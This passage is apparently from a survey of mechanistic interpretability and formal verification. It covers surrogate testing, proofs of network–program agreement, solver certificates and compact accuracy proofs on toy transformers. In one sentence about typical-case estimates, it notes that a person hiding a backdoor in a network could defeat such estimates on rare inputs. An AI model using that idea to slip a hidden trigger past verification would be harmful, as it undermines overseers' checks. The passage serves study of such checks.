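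The low Jacobian scores call for some caution, because Olah argues that a good surrogate shouldn't match perfectly and because the comparison covers only small changes around ordinary inputs. For cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence, from two models, that the more a feature contributes to later layers, the less it resembles any single unit. This fits the idea that the surrogate adds cross-layer links that the original network doesn't have, but doesn't establish it.

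### Testing what training did not cover

A surrogate's low error on its training data is weak evidence that it works the way the network does, because it was trained to have low error there. A better test compares it with the network under conditions that training didn't include. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested two kinds of transcoder on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Both did well on the measure of error they had been trained to reduce, but worse on another.

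The simplest such condition is a new input. An input of 0.9, 1 and 1 exposes Olah's memorized feature, much as more deeply nested brackets exposed the simplified networks of Friedman and colleagues.

Interventions can show that a surrogate computes its answer differently from the network, even when it is right on every input. At (1, −1, 1, −1), the Boolean network has *e* = 1, *g* = 1 and *i* = 1. If a tester sets *e* to 0 before the second layer runs, *i* becomes 0. The formula i′ still gives 1 because it does not use *e*. More generally, if a tester blocks information that a later layer depends on and the surrogate predicts no effect, the surrogate has left out a step of the network's computation.

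Researchers have to measure the effect in the original network. In an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, and the model's answer for the state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the surrogate but the answer comes from the real model, so the check is partly independent of the surrogate. A surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict changes that don't occur.

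Some successful predictions are weaker evidence than others. Suppose the surrogate implies that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. If a tester suppresses A and holds attention fixed, B falls almost automatically, because the predicted link comes from the same fixed weights that carry the change. Ameisen and colleagues say that this confirmation comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the probability of the word also fall.

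They also measured such effects across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 means the same order. They then disturbed the corrected surrogate and the model in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. The surrogate is therefore least reliable on long chains of steps, where a collapse would also matter most.

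The tests in the case studies were coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. Such a test can confirm that a group of features pushes the model in the predicted direction, but it provides much less evidence about the individual links.

Some parts of a surrogate do pass a demanding test. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders for Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section, and found features that copy units known to take part in addition. Removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy on additions from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, whereas removing the supposed carry variable had barely lowered it.

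### Whether agreement on new cases is enough

If the purpose is to predict what a network will do in new situations, one could argue that a surrogate only needs to agree with the network on a wide enough range of unfamiliar inputs, whatever route it takes. For the Boolean network, that range has to extend beyond the region where all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. Although i′ is built from the 16 inputs with values of 1 and −1, it equals *i* throughout that region, so millions of random tests there would find no counterexample. At *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5, *c* = *d* = 0, the network gives 1 and i′ gives 0.

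Other surrogates take a different route but give the same answer as the network on every input. For example, the absolute value of *x* equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. The two formulas agree for every number and have the same slopes, so neither testing new inputs nor matching Jacobians can distinguish them. Only the first has a part that becomes active for negative numbers, which matters to anyone who plans to edit or monitor the network. The route also matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model calculates a result or has memorized it, since both can give the same answers.

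Only interventions can settle such questions, and a tester can't try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones. They split the model's own weight tables into simple parts instead of training a separate surrogate. About 10,000 of these parts are in use, and an average input needs 205 of them at each position. Training requires that removing the supposedly unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, preserve the output. This rules out cases in which two parts seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel when both are removed.

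To test the result, Bushnaq and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the combination that changes the model's output most. They measured the change as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, so the explanation no longer held. They doubt that a good explanation should withstand every such attack, but they leave open how much it should withstand.

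## Proving that program and network agree

A search for counterexamples can refute a candidate translation, but only a proof that covers every input in the domain can show that the translation is sound. Compiler writers have faced this problem for decades. A compiler translates a program that people can read into one that a machine can run, and a single fault in the compiler can corrupt every program it compiles.

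### Checking each translation separately

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), proposed checking each translation after the compiler produces it. They preferred this to proving once that the compiler always translates correctly, because that proof is extremely complex and has to be redone every time the compiler changes. In their method, a program called the analyser receives the source and its translation and searches for a proof that they agree. If it finds one, it outputs the proof for a second, much simpler program to check. If it doesn't, it returns a counterexample, which is a run in which the source and translation behave differently.

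Pnueli and colleagues use the example of a program that reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and then reads another. In the source language, each new value takes one step. The C translation needs several instructions for the same step, and its variables are out of date in between. They therefore compare the two programs at one fixed point in the C program's loop, where its variables agree with those of the source. A *refinement mapping* turns states of the C program into states of the source program. The proof then uses induction to show that if the states correspond before a step, they still correspond after it.

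Much of this carries over to networks. A checker can examine one network and one candidate without knowing how anyone found the candidate, so a proof would remove any doubts about pruning or trained constants. The refinement mapping corresponds to an alignment map. But a compiler follows a fixed plan, so its developers know where in the translated program to compare states, whereas training doesn't show us where to compare them in a network. Compiled code is also supposed to match its source exactly. Most short translations of networks are approximations, so we often already know that a proof of an exact match will fail.

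The method also needs a single formal language for both the network and the program. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) provides the network half, for networks without recurrence or attention. Its software imports a trained network with its weights into Isabelle/HOL, a system in which people write mathematical proofs and a computer checks every step. A readable program could be written in the same logic, and its agreement with the network would then be an ordinary theorem to prove. So far, Brucker and Stell have used the system to prove safety and correctness properties of small example networks.

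### What certainty costs

If the domain is small and finite, as it is for the modular addition network, we can prove that the program and the network agree by running both on every input. This is impossible for most larger domains. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and a domain of real numbers has infinitely many points.

Wurm proved that checking whether a rule φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) holds for every input to a ReLU network N is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. Here the justification is a list of which units are on and which are off at some input that breaks the rule. With those states fixed, as on a branch of Aytekin's decision tree, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard method can quickly confirm that such an input exists. The hard part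 is finding the right list. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in co-NP, and most computer scientists doubt that any of them has a fast method that works in every case.

The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "A or B or not C". Wurm turns any such list into a network. Let *f* be the function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers larger numbers to 1, which takes a few ReLU units. For every variable of the formula the network has an input *x* between 0 and 1, from which it computes

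v = f(2x − 1) for "true", and v′ = f(1 − 2x) for "false"

The first is positive only if *x* is above one half, and the second only if *x* is below it. For each clause, the network adds up the three corresponding values and applies *f* to the total, giving a number *c*. With *q* clauses, the output is

ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1))

The output can reach 1 only if every *c* is 1. Each clause then contains at least one positive value, and these values give an assignment that satisfies the formula. So the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is correct exactly when no such assignment exists. A method that could always check such rules quickly could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

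The same network shows that proving agreement can be hard even when the program is simple and the tolerance is generous. If the formula can't be satisfied, then at every input in the domain some clause has a value of 0, so the network outputs 0 everywhere. Otherwise it outputs 1 somewhere. The one-line program "return 0" is therefore sound for this network, with any tolerance below 1, exactly when the formula has no solution. The construction needs only four hidden layers, but it is a worst case and gives little indication of how hard a particular trained network will be to check. For example, Thrun's procedure proved thousands of rules about a robot arm in the 1990s.

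A set of rules can also be checked for two properties that don't depend on any particular network. The rules are *consistent* if some network could satisfy them all, and *exhaustive* if they allow at most one output for every input. The rule "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, since both ReLU and the function that always returns 0 satisfy it. Adding "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" makes the set inconsistent, because the two rules require different outputs at 0. The set is still not exhaustive, because neither rule applies at 2. Wurm shows that checking either property is at least as hard as checking whether a rule is correct, in the sense that it is co-NP-hard.

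Wurm also proves that a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of the usual kinds of rule can describe only a network whose output is the same for every input. The conditions and conclusions of these rules are made of linear inequalities, and the conclusions refer only to the output. If the output varies, there is a small box of inputs where it slopes and where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. We can change the outputs slightly inside the box, using only values that the network already takes there, and every rule will still hold, so the rules don't determine the network's output exactly. This hardly matters for a classifier, because only the class has to be right, but rules for a numerical output need conclusions with formulas that mention the input, like those at the ends of the branches in a decision tree.

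For networks that read inputs of any length, a general checking method may not exist. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a network could run a machine a little further with each symbol it reads, and accept once the machine halts. The program that always rejects is then a sound translation if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. There are similar results for idealized transformers. Real recurrent networks round their numbers, so they have finitely many states. Comparing one with an automaton must therefore end eventually, though the number of states can be enormous.

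### Splitting cases

Solvers cope with ReLU networks by combining two methods: they calculate bounds on what each unit can do, and they split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The two-unit network N and the tent formula 1 − |1 − *s*|, where *s* = x + y, make a convenient test, because we already know that they agree on the unit square. A solver that knows only ReLU can write |1 − *s*| as ReLU(1 − *s*) + ReLU(*s* − 1). The difference between network and formula is then

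d = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(1 − s) − 1

On the unit square, *s* is between 0 and 2, so the three ReLU terms lie between 0 and 2, 0 and 1, and 0 and 1. These bounds ignore how the units depend on each other, so they only show that *d* is between −2 and 2. They also show that the first unit never switches off, so the solver only needs to split at *s* = 1. If *s* is at most 1, *d* is *s* − 0 + (1 − *s*) − 1, which is 0. If *s* is at least 1, *d* is *s* − (*s* − 1) + 0 − 1, which is also 0. The program and network therefore agree at every point in the square.

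If *x* and *y* can range from −1 to 1, *s* can be negative, so the first unit also needs a split. When *s* is negative, *d* equals −*s*, so the solver finds a counterexample such as (−1, −1).

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe how Marabou, a widely used solver, searches for a counterexample. It first drops the requirement that each ReLU unit output the larger of its input and zero, and looks for a solution to the remaining linear constraints. If there is none, the case contains no counterexample. If there is one and every unit in it meets the ReLU requirement, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a unit that violates the requirement, splits the case into one with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats the process on each. Good bounds rule out many cases early, but the number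 of cases can still double with every unit at worst, and the solver may run out of time without an answer.

The candidate program must also be one that the solver can express. ReLU units, comparisons and weighted sums are easy. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies an exponential, so the solver has to approximate the result with upper and lower bounds. This difficulty applies to the D-RASP programs as much as to the transformers they came from.

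### Circuits with guarantees

Solvers take one network as input, but checking a translation means comparing two objects. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, solve this by combining a network with a copy in which constants replace everything outside one circuit. The two form a single larger network with a shared input. The solver then searches a region for an input at which the two outputs differ by more than δ. The tent example used the same method on a small scale. The region consists of all inputs within a fixed distance of some chosen examples, such as all images that differ only slightly from a set of test images. If the solver finishes without finding such an input, the circuit is behaviourally sound on that whole region with tolerance δ.

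The second guarantee concerns the replacement values. The circuit reads one of the chosen examples, while the rest of the network takes the values it would have on some other input. The output must stay within δ for every other input in a continuous region. Unlike causal scrubbing, this proof takes all the outside values from one input at a time, but it covers every input in the region.

Hadad and colleagues used the solver α,β-CROWN to run their method on image classifiers that are standard in verification research. They report that tiny changes to the input could break the agreement between a network and circuits chosen by sampling. A guarantee that holds near the test images likewise doesn't extend to an image of something else.

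They also want circuits to be small, and they show with a toy example that "as small as possible" has several meanings. The example has two Boolean inputs and six components, whose outputs the network combines with XOR:

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the whole network returns x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also returns x₂, and it is minimal in the sense that removing any single component makes it fail. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which still returns x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} meets a stricter standard, since no smaller part of it gives the right answer, but it is twice the size of {v₁}. An algorithm that repeatedly tries to remove single components can stop at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, and the number of solver calls it needs may grow with the square of the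 number of components.

The stricter circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, though both reproduce the network exactly. A proof of agreement therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. It also doesn't make a circuit readable. Someone still has to describe what the remaining units compute, and that description is another candidate translation that needs its own check.

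### Rules about inner layers

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that guesses rules about a network and can try to prove them. A rule has the form "if these units of an inner layer are in these states, the output has this property". The tool runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activity in the chosen layer and trains a decision tree to predict the output from it. Any branch whose training examples all have the same outcome becomes a rule. The user can test the rule on new data or have the verifier Marabou try to prove it.

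The main example is a classifier of handwritten digits with two convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the image) followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule for the digit 2, it showed in 20 minutes that the network would not prefer any of the digits 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. About 95 per cent of the held-out images that met this rule's conditions were correctly classified as 2. Some of the other 5 per cent may be counterexamples.

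The successful proof is less impressive than it looks. Its rule concerns the layer of ten units, which seems to hold one score for each digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on the others. For eight of the other nine digits, the limit is 1,778.3 or lower, so the rule itself guarantees that 5 scores higher. Only the comparison with 9, whose limit is 2,664, required any knowledge of the network. The proof stalled on the rule for 2, which concerns the layer of 32 units, one step further from the answer.

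The scope of a proof also needs checking, because it can be anything from a large region to a single run. Gopinath and colleagues first restrict the inputs and the layer's values to the ranges that occurred among training images that fit the rule. If the proof fails there, the tool fixes the layer at its values for one example, and if necessary fixes the input as well. That last attempt has to succeed, because it covers a single image that the network is already known to classify as required.

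Gopinath and colleagues also tried the inference step on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. The task was to predict, from 263,168 numbers in one of CLIP's inner layers, whether it would correctly tell a car from a truck. The tool extracted rules that were right on every training example they covered, but it didn't attempt a proof. On test images, the rule for correct answers was right 67.0 per cent of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so picking images at random would have been right 67.1 per cent of the time. They see potential in these rules, but this one did no better than chance on new images.

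Rules about inner layers are also useful in proofs, even if the rules aren't readable. To prove that every input with property A leads to an output with property B, one can find a pattern σ in a middle layer, then prove that A leads to σ and that σ leads to B. Each of these proofs involves only part of the network.

### Proving most decisions and flagging the rest

If translating a whole network takes too much computation, a partial translation may still be useful, as long as users know when it applies. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train one or more small networks alongside a large one, and the combined model outputs "yes" if any of these networks does. Whenever a small network outputs "yes", the large one has no influence on the answer. The small networks are meant to be simple enough to convert into *binary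 decision diagrams*, which are charts of yes-or-no tests on the inputs in a fixed order, with duplicate parts merged. A computer can quickly answer many questions about such a diagram, such as whether a change of gender could ever change the result.

If the diagram of a small network outputs "yes", the model is guaranteed by construction to output "yes" too. If only the large network outputs "yes", the system flags the decision for a person to examine. In tests on four public data sets, a single small network settled between 75 per cent of the positive decisions (on data about reoffending) and 94 per cent (on census data about income). Negative decisions have no such guarantee, because they depend on every network, including the large one.

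The paper's own timings cast doubt on its best figure, the 94 per cent for the income data. Converting a network with ten hidden units took 3.5 seconds for 15 yes-or-no inputs, 103 seconds for 20, and about 45 minutes for 25. The income data has 113 such inputs, so unless its small network is unusually easy to convert, nobody could produce the diagram that the 94 per cent relies on. The reoffending data, with 18 inputs and the lowest coverage, is a more realistic case.

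A guarantee about what the model does also doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct. In the same tests, the small networks answered "yes" in between 15 and 32 per cent of the cases where the correct answer was "no", and the large network can't change those answers. Because Brassart and Simon train the readable part together with the rest, the method gives no guarantee about a network that already exists. They suggest training the small networks to imitate an existing large one instead. Each "yes" from a small network would then be a claim about the large network and would need its own proof.

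### Who checks the checker

Solvers are large programs, and Desmartin and colleagues point out that they have had bugs and rounding errors that an attacker could exploit. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the program and the network on it. It is harder to confirm a report that no counterexample exists, which is the result that soundness depends on.

Marabou can back up such a report with a certificate that records how it split the problem and why each final case is impossible. The reason is always a combination of the case's linear constraints that gives a false statement. For example, if a case contains x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1.2, subtracting the second from the first gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false, so no input satisfies both. The Farkas lemma guarantees that every impossible set of linear constraints has such a combination. Finding it can be hard, but checking it takes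 only multiplication and addition. The checker also confirms that every input falls into at least one case.

Pnueli and colleagues had the same division of labour in mind. Desmartin and colleagues went further and proved that if their checker accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. They wrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They tried it on two networks, with 137 and 32 ReLU units, and it accepted all 456 certificates. Checking a certificate took about 25 seconds on average, while Marabou needed between 5 and 6 seconds to find each proof and Marabou's own unproven checker took a few hundredths of a second or less.

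The test left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off some of the shortcuts that let Marabou handle larger problems, because they have not yet proved those shortcuts sound. The proof starts from the list of constraints, so a mistake in turning the network and the claim into constraints would go unnoticed. Finally, the proof covers an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its numbers at every step.

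### What BlockCert certifies

All of these proofs concern networks far smaller than a language model. The rules for CLIP describe a larger network, but nobody proved them. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports "certified" extraction from the language models GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The method divides a transformer into blocks, each consisting of one layer's attention and MLP, extracts a replacement for each block, and combines the blocks' errors into a bound on the whole model's error.

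The combination rests on a theorem. Let εᵢ be the largest possible difference between block *i* and its replacement when both get the same input. Let Lᵢ be the block's *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the original and the replacement model already differ by *e* when they reach block *i*, they differ by at most Lᵢ*e* + εᵢ after it. Repeating this step for every block gives

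total error ≤ Σ εᵢ ∏ Lⱼ

where the product runs over all the blocks after block *i*. Andric checked the proof in Lean, a system similar to Isabelle, and there is no reason to doubt it.

Unfortunately, the bound grows quickly with the number of blocks. With an error of 0.01 per block and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound is 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 22 blocks, the number in TinyLlama, it is about 41,943. If no block magnified differences, it would be 0.22. Errors can multiply across blocks, whereas the failure rates of successive steps in the tests of Palumbo and colleagues could at worst add up.

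Andric calculated upper bounds of about 160,000 to 600,000 on the Lipschitz constants of five of TinyLlama's blocks. If the other blocks are similar, the bound for the whole model has more than a hundred digits. The largest error Andric measured was about 2. Bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic, but blocks can still magnify differences. When Andric weakened the MLP in block 15, a change of 4.26 at that block grew to 42.23 by the end of the model, a factor of about 1.5 for each of the six remaining blocks.

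The theorem's conditions have not been established for these models. The theorem requires εᵢ to hold for every possible input, but Andric measured it only on recorded prompts. The main tests of TinyLlama used ten prompts, with 251 tokens in total. The Lipschitz limits for the MLPs hold only within a limited region, and Andric describes the general Lipschitz property as an assumption. A block can count as certified even if up to 6 per cent of its tokens fall outside the error tolerance. Each certificate records these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered the data. Andric says the certificates are evidence about the recorded prompts and not guarantees for all inputs.

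The small errors don't show that the method can extract anything readable, either. In every experiment, the replacement block is a copy of the original with the same weights, run by different software, so the errors come only from differences in arithmetic. That is why a TinyLlama built from such copies predicts text almost exactly as well as the original. A readable program for a block would have a much larger εᵢ, which would be magnified in the theorem's bound in the same way. Putting the program and the network in one solver query avoids this magnification, but solvers can't yet handle a model of this size. The remaining option is to prove something weaker than agreement on every input, such as a lower limit on the network's accuracy.

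## Grading an explanation by the proof it supports

A lower limit on a network's accuracy is easier to prove than agreement on every input, and the work the proof takes can help grade an explanation of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that anyone can prove a network's accuracy on a finite domain by running it on every input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less work, because a good explanation shows which inputs the network treats alike. If the explanation is wrong or has gaps, the proof has to allow for whatever the network might do there, and the guaranteed accuracy falls.

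### Cost and tightness

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a number *b*. It must come with a mathematical proof that *b* never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever weights and explanation it receives, so that a bad explanation can lower *b* but can't produce a false guarantee. Without this proof, the verifier might accept an explanation that consists only of the claim that the network is always right.

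*Proof cost* is the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, because the record of those operations makes up almost the whole proof. *Tightness* is *b* divided by the true accuracy. A verifier that always returns 0 performs no operations, but its bound has a tightness of 0, which researchers call *vacuous*. Brute force, which runs the network on every input, has a tightness of 1 but requires a very large number of operations. An explanation is good if it lets a verifier reach a tightness close to 1 with far fewer operations than brute force.

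When an explanation doesn't account for part of a network, a verifier gives that part the values that would most reduce the network's accuracy. Causal scrubbing instead gives the supposedly irrelevant parts values from randomly chosen inputs.

If each input has one right answer, a lower bound on the network's accuracy is also a lower bound on the match accuracy of any correct program. Suppose a verifier proves that a network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time. The program "return the largest number" then matches the network on at least 95 per cent of inputs, with no uncertainty from sampling. Every other correct program for the task gets the same figure, so rival explanations must be distinguished by how much work each one saves in the proof.

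### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a width of 32, for a total of 8,320 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40, the next is 39 and the other two are much smaller, 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

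The simplest way to reduce the verifier's work relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the verifier checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and only one of the other two, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The verifier therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, assuming the least favourable order for each.

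A proof that takes less computation works through pairs. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the verifier can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the most harmful of them is present. In principle, replacing the whole table of attention scores with a single rising scale and bounding the error would take even less computation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
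|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with a cruder way of adding limits | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with attention reduced to one scale | 4 million | 67.5% |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. Working through combinations of three cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Going from combinations of three to pairs reduces the operations by much less and lowers the guarantee by much more. Reducing attention to one scale doesn't reduce the number of operations in networks this small.

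The cruder proof in the table fails because it adds minimums that cannot occur together. Suppose a total has two parts, and both depend on a setting that is either A or B. The first part is 10 under A and 0 under B. The second is within 1 of 0 under A and within 1 of 10 under B. The total is never below 9. But a verifier that finds the minimum of each part separately adds 0 from setting B to −1 from setting A and gets a lower limit of −1. If it first moves the second part's average under each setting into the first part, the first part becomes 10 under both settings, the second varies by at most 1 from 0, and the lower limit is 9. This change raises the guarantee for the pairs proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

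Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding. They measured understanding by counting the numbers an explanation leaves unexplained. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for combinations of three and 8,000 for pairs. This measure makes the explanations look somewhat better than they are, since the network has only 8,320 weights, about as many numbers as the pairs proof leaves unexplained.

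Better evidence comes from comparing networks under the same proof strategy. The more accurately a single scale described a network's attention scores, the tighter its bound tended to be for the same amount of computation. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this accuracy accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. The researchers acknowledge that they learned little new about the networks from the proofs, and they found no way to handle the copying step with little computation.

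### Small errors and worst cases

The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. In the product, the strongest pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern causes a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save work during verification. Each simplification also causes a small error, but the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy useless.

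Suppose 1,000 parts of a network each add an error of either +0.01 or −0.01 to a score. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and add up to 10. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is usually around 0.3, and even the largest total among a million inputs would almost certainly be below 2. If the right answer leads by 3 on every input, the network is very unlikely to make a mistake on any of them, but a verifier that assumes the worst case can't guarantee the right answer for any of them.

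Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case more study of the network wouldn't help. They suggest that future work might use typical-case estimates instead of worst-case proofs, and cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. The idea is to treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the made-up example, this would give the realistic figure of 0.3.

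A typical-case estimate no longer rules out counterexamples. If all 1,000 errors are positive on one rare kind of input, the estimate is wrong for those inputs, and someone who hides a backdoor in a network could arrange this. The estimate still differs from a random test because it is calculated from the weights and depends on an explanation of them, so it could be a fair way to grade explanations even where it is too weak to certify a network.

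### Adding on a clock face

This kind of grading is well suited to comparing rival explanations, and researchers have proposed several for small networks trained on arithmetic. The best-known arithmetic task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Palumbo and colleagues used it in one of their case studies.

The program in that case study, which Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023, is now known as the "clock". It places the numbers *a* and *b* as points on a circle, multiplies their coordinates to add the two angles, and scores each possible answer *c*:

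clock score = cos(k(a + b − c))

Here *k* sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. Zhong and colleagues found a different algorithm in the same year and called it the "pizza". It takes the midpoint between the two points, finds the direction of the midpoint from the centre, and doubles the angle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling gives 8. The midpoint between 11 and 1 lies in the direction of 12, and doubling gives 12 again, which is also right. But the midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction. The score therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the two points approach opposite sides:

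pizza score = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The networks avoid this weakness by using several circles with different values of *k*, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither account explains how the MLP turns its input into its output. Nanda and colleagues showed that a few waves describe both the input and the output, and they analysed the network's last step. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles the angle. This brute-force proof establishes what the MLP does, but not how.

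According to Zhong and colleagues, a network may learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm, depending on how far its design lets attention vary with the input. Comparing only a network's outputs with the two formulas could lead someone to pick the wrong algorithm, because the outputs of supposed pizza networks look more like the clock formula than the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues trace this to extra waves at twice each main frequency, which make up for the missing signal when the two points are nearly opposite.

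Their own account fills the gap in the pizza algorithm. Each unit of the MLP responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. With enough units, spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral. If *s* is the direction of the midpoint, so that 2*s* = k(a + b), then

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

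where φ runs once around the circle. Every unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area under this curve. In a one-layer transformer with 512 units, trained on addition with remainders after division by 59, the output angle of each unit was almost exactly twice its input angle. Another 150 networks confirmed the pattern.

To test the account, Yip and colleagues calculated a limit on the approximation's error from the units' angles and weights, without running the MLP on all 3,481 inputs. They counted the limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the integral. This standard is lenient, but neither of the earlier accounts gave any such limit without brute force. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the comparison covers only the |z|/2 part. The z/2 part integrates to zero, so an error can't be measured relative to it, but the researchers could simplify that part separately because it is linear.

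### Combining shuffles

The rivalry is more direct for *groups*, which are sets of operations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. Each network takes two shuffles and has to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each unit in the network's one hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, applies ReLU, and raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

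Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices, or tables of numbers:

1. It turns each shuffle into a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles.
2. Its ReLU units multiply the two matrices.
3. It compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer and gives the highest score to the one that matches.

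They offered four lines of evidence and showed that the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition is a special case. They found that the weights of each unit come from a single *representation*, meaning one way of turning shuffles into matrices.

Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a process of elimination. In their account, a typical unit tests one condition, such as whether the combined shuffle moves card 2 to place 4. If it does, the two numbers the unit adds cancel out and the unit stays off. Otherwise, the unit can switch on and favour all the answers that don't move card 2 to place 4. Together, the units eliminate every answer except the right one. As evidence, Stander and colleagues showed that a unit's weights are nearly the same for all the shuffles within certain families, called *cosets*, and ran a series of interventions.

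Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sets of observations were correct but that neither account explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how ReLU units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had said when a unit's two numbers cancel, but not what they add up to otherwise. If the sum were close to zero for many other inputs, the network would fail. They also left out the fixed number that the network adds to each answer's score.

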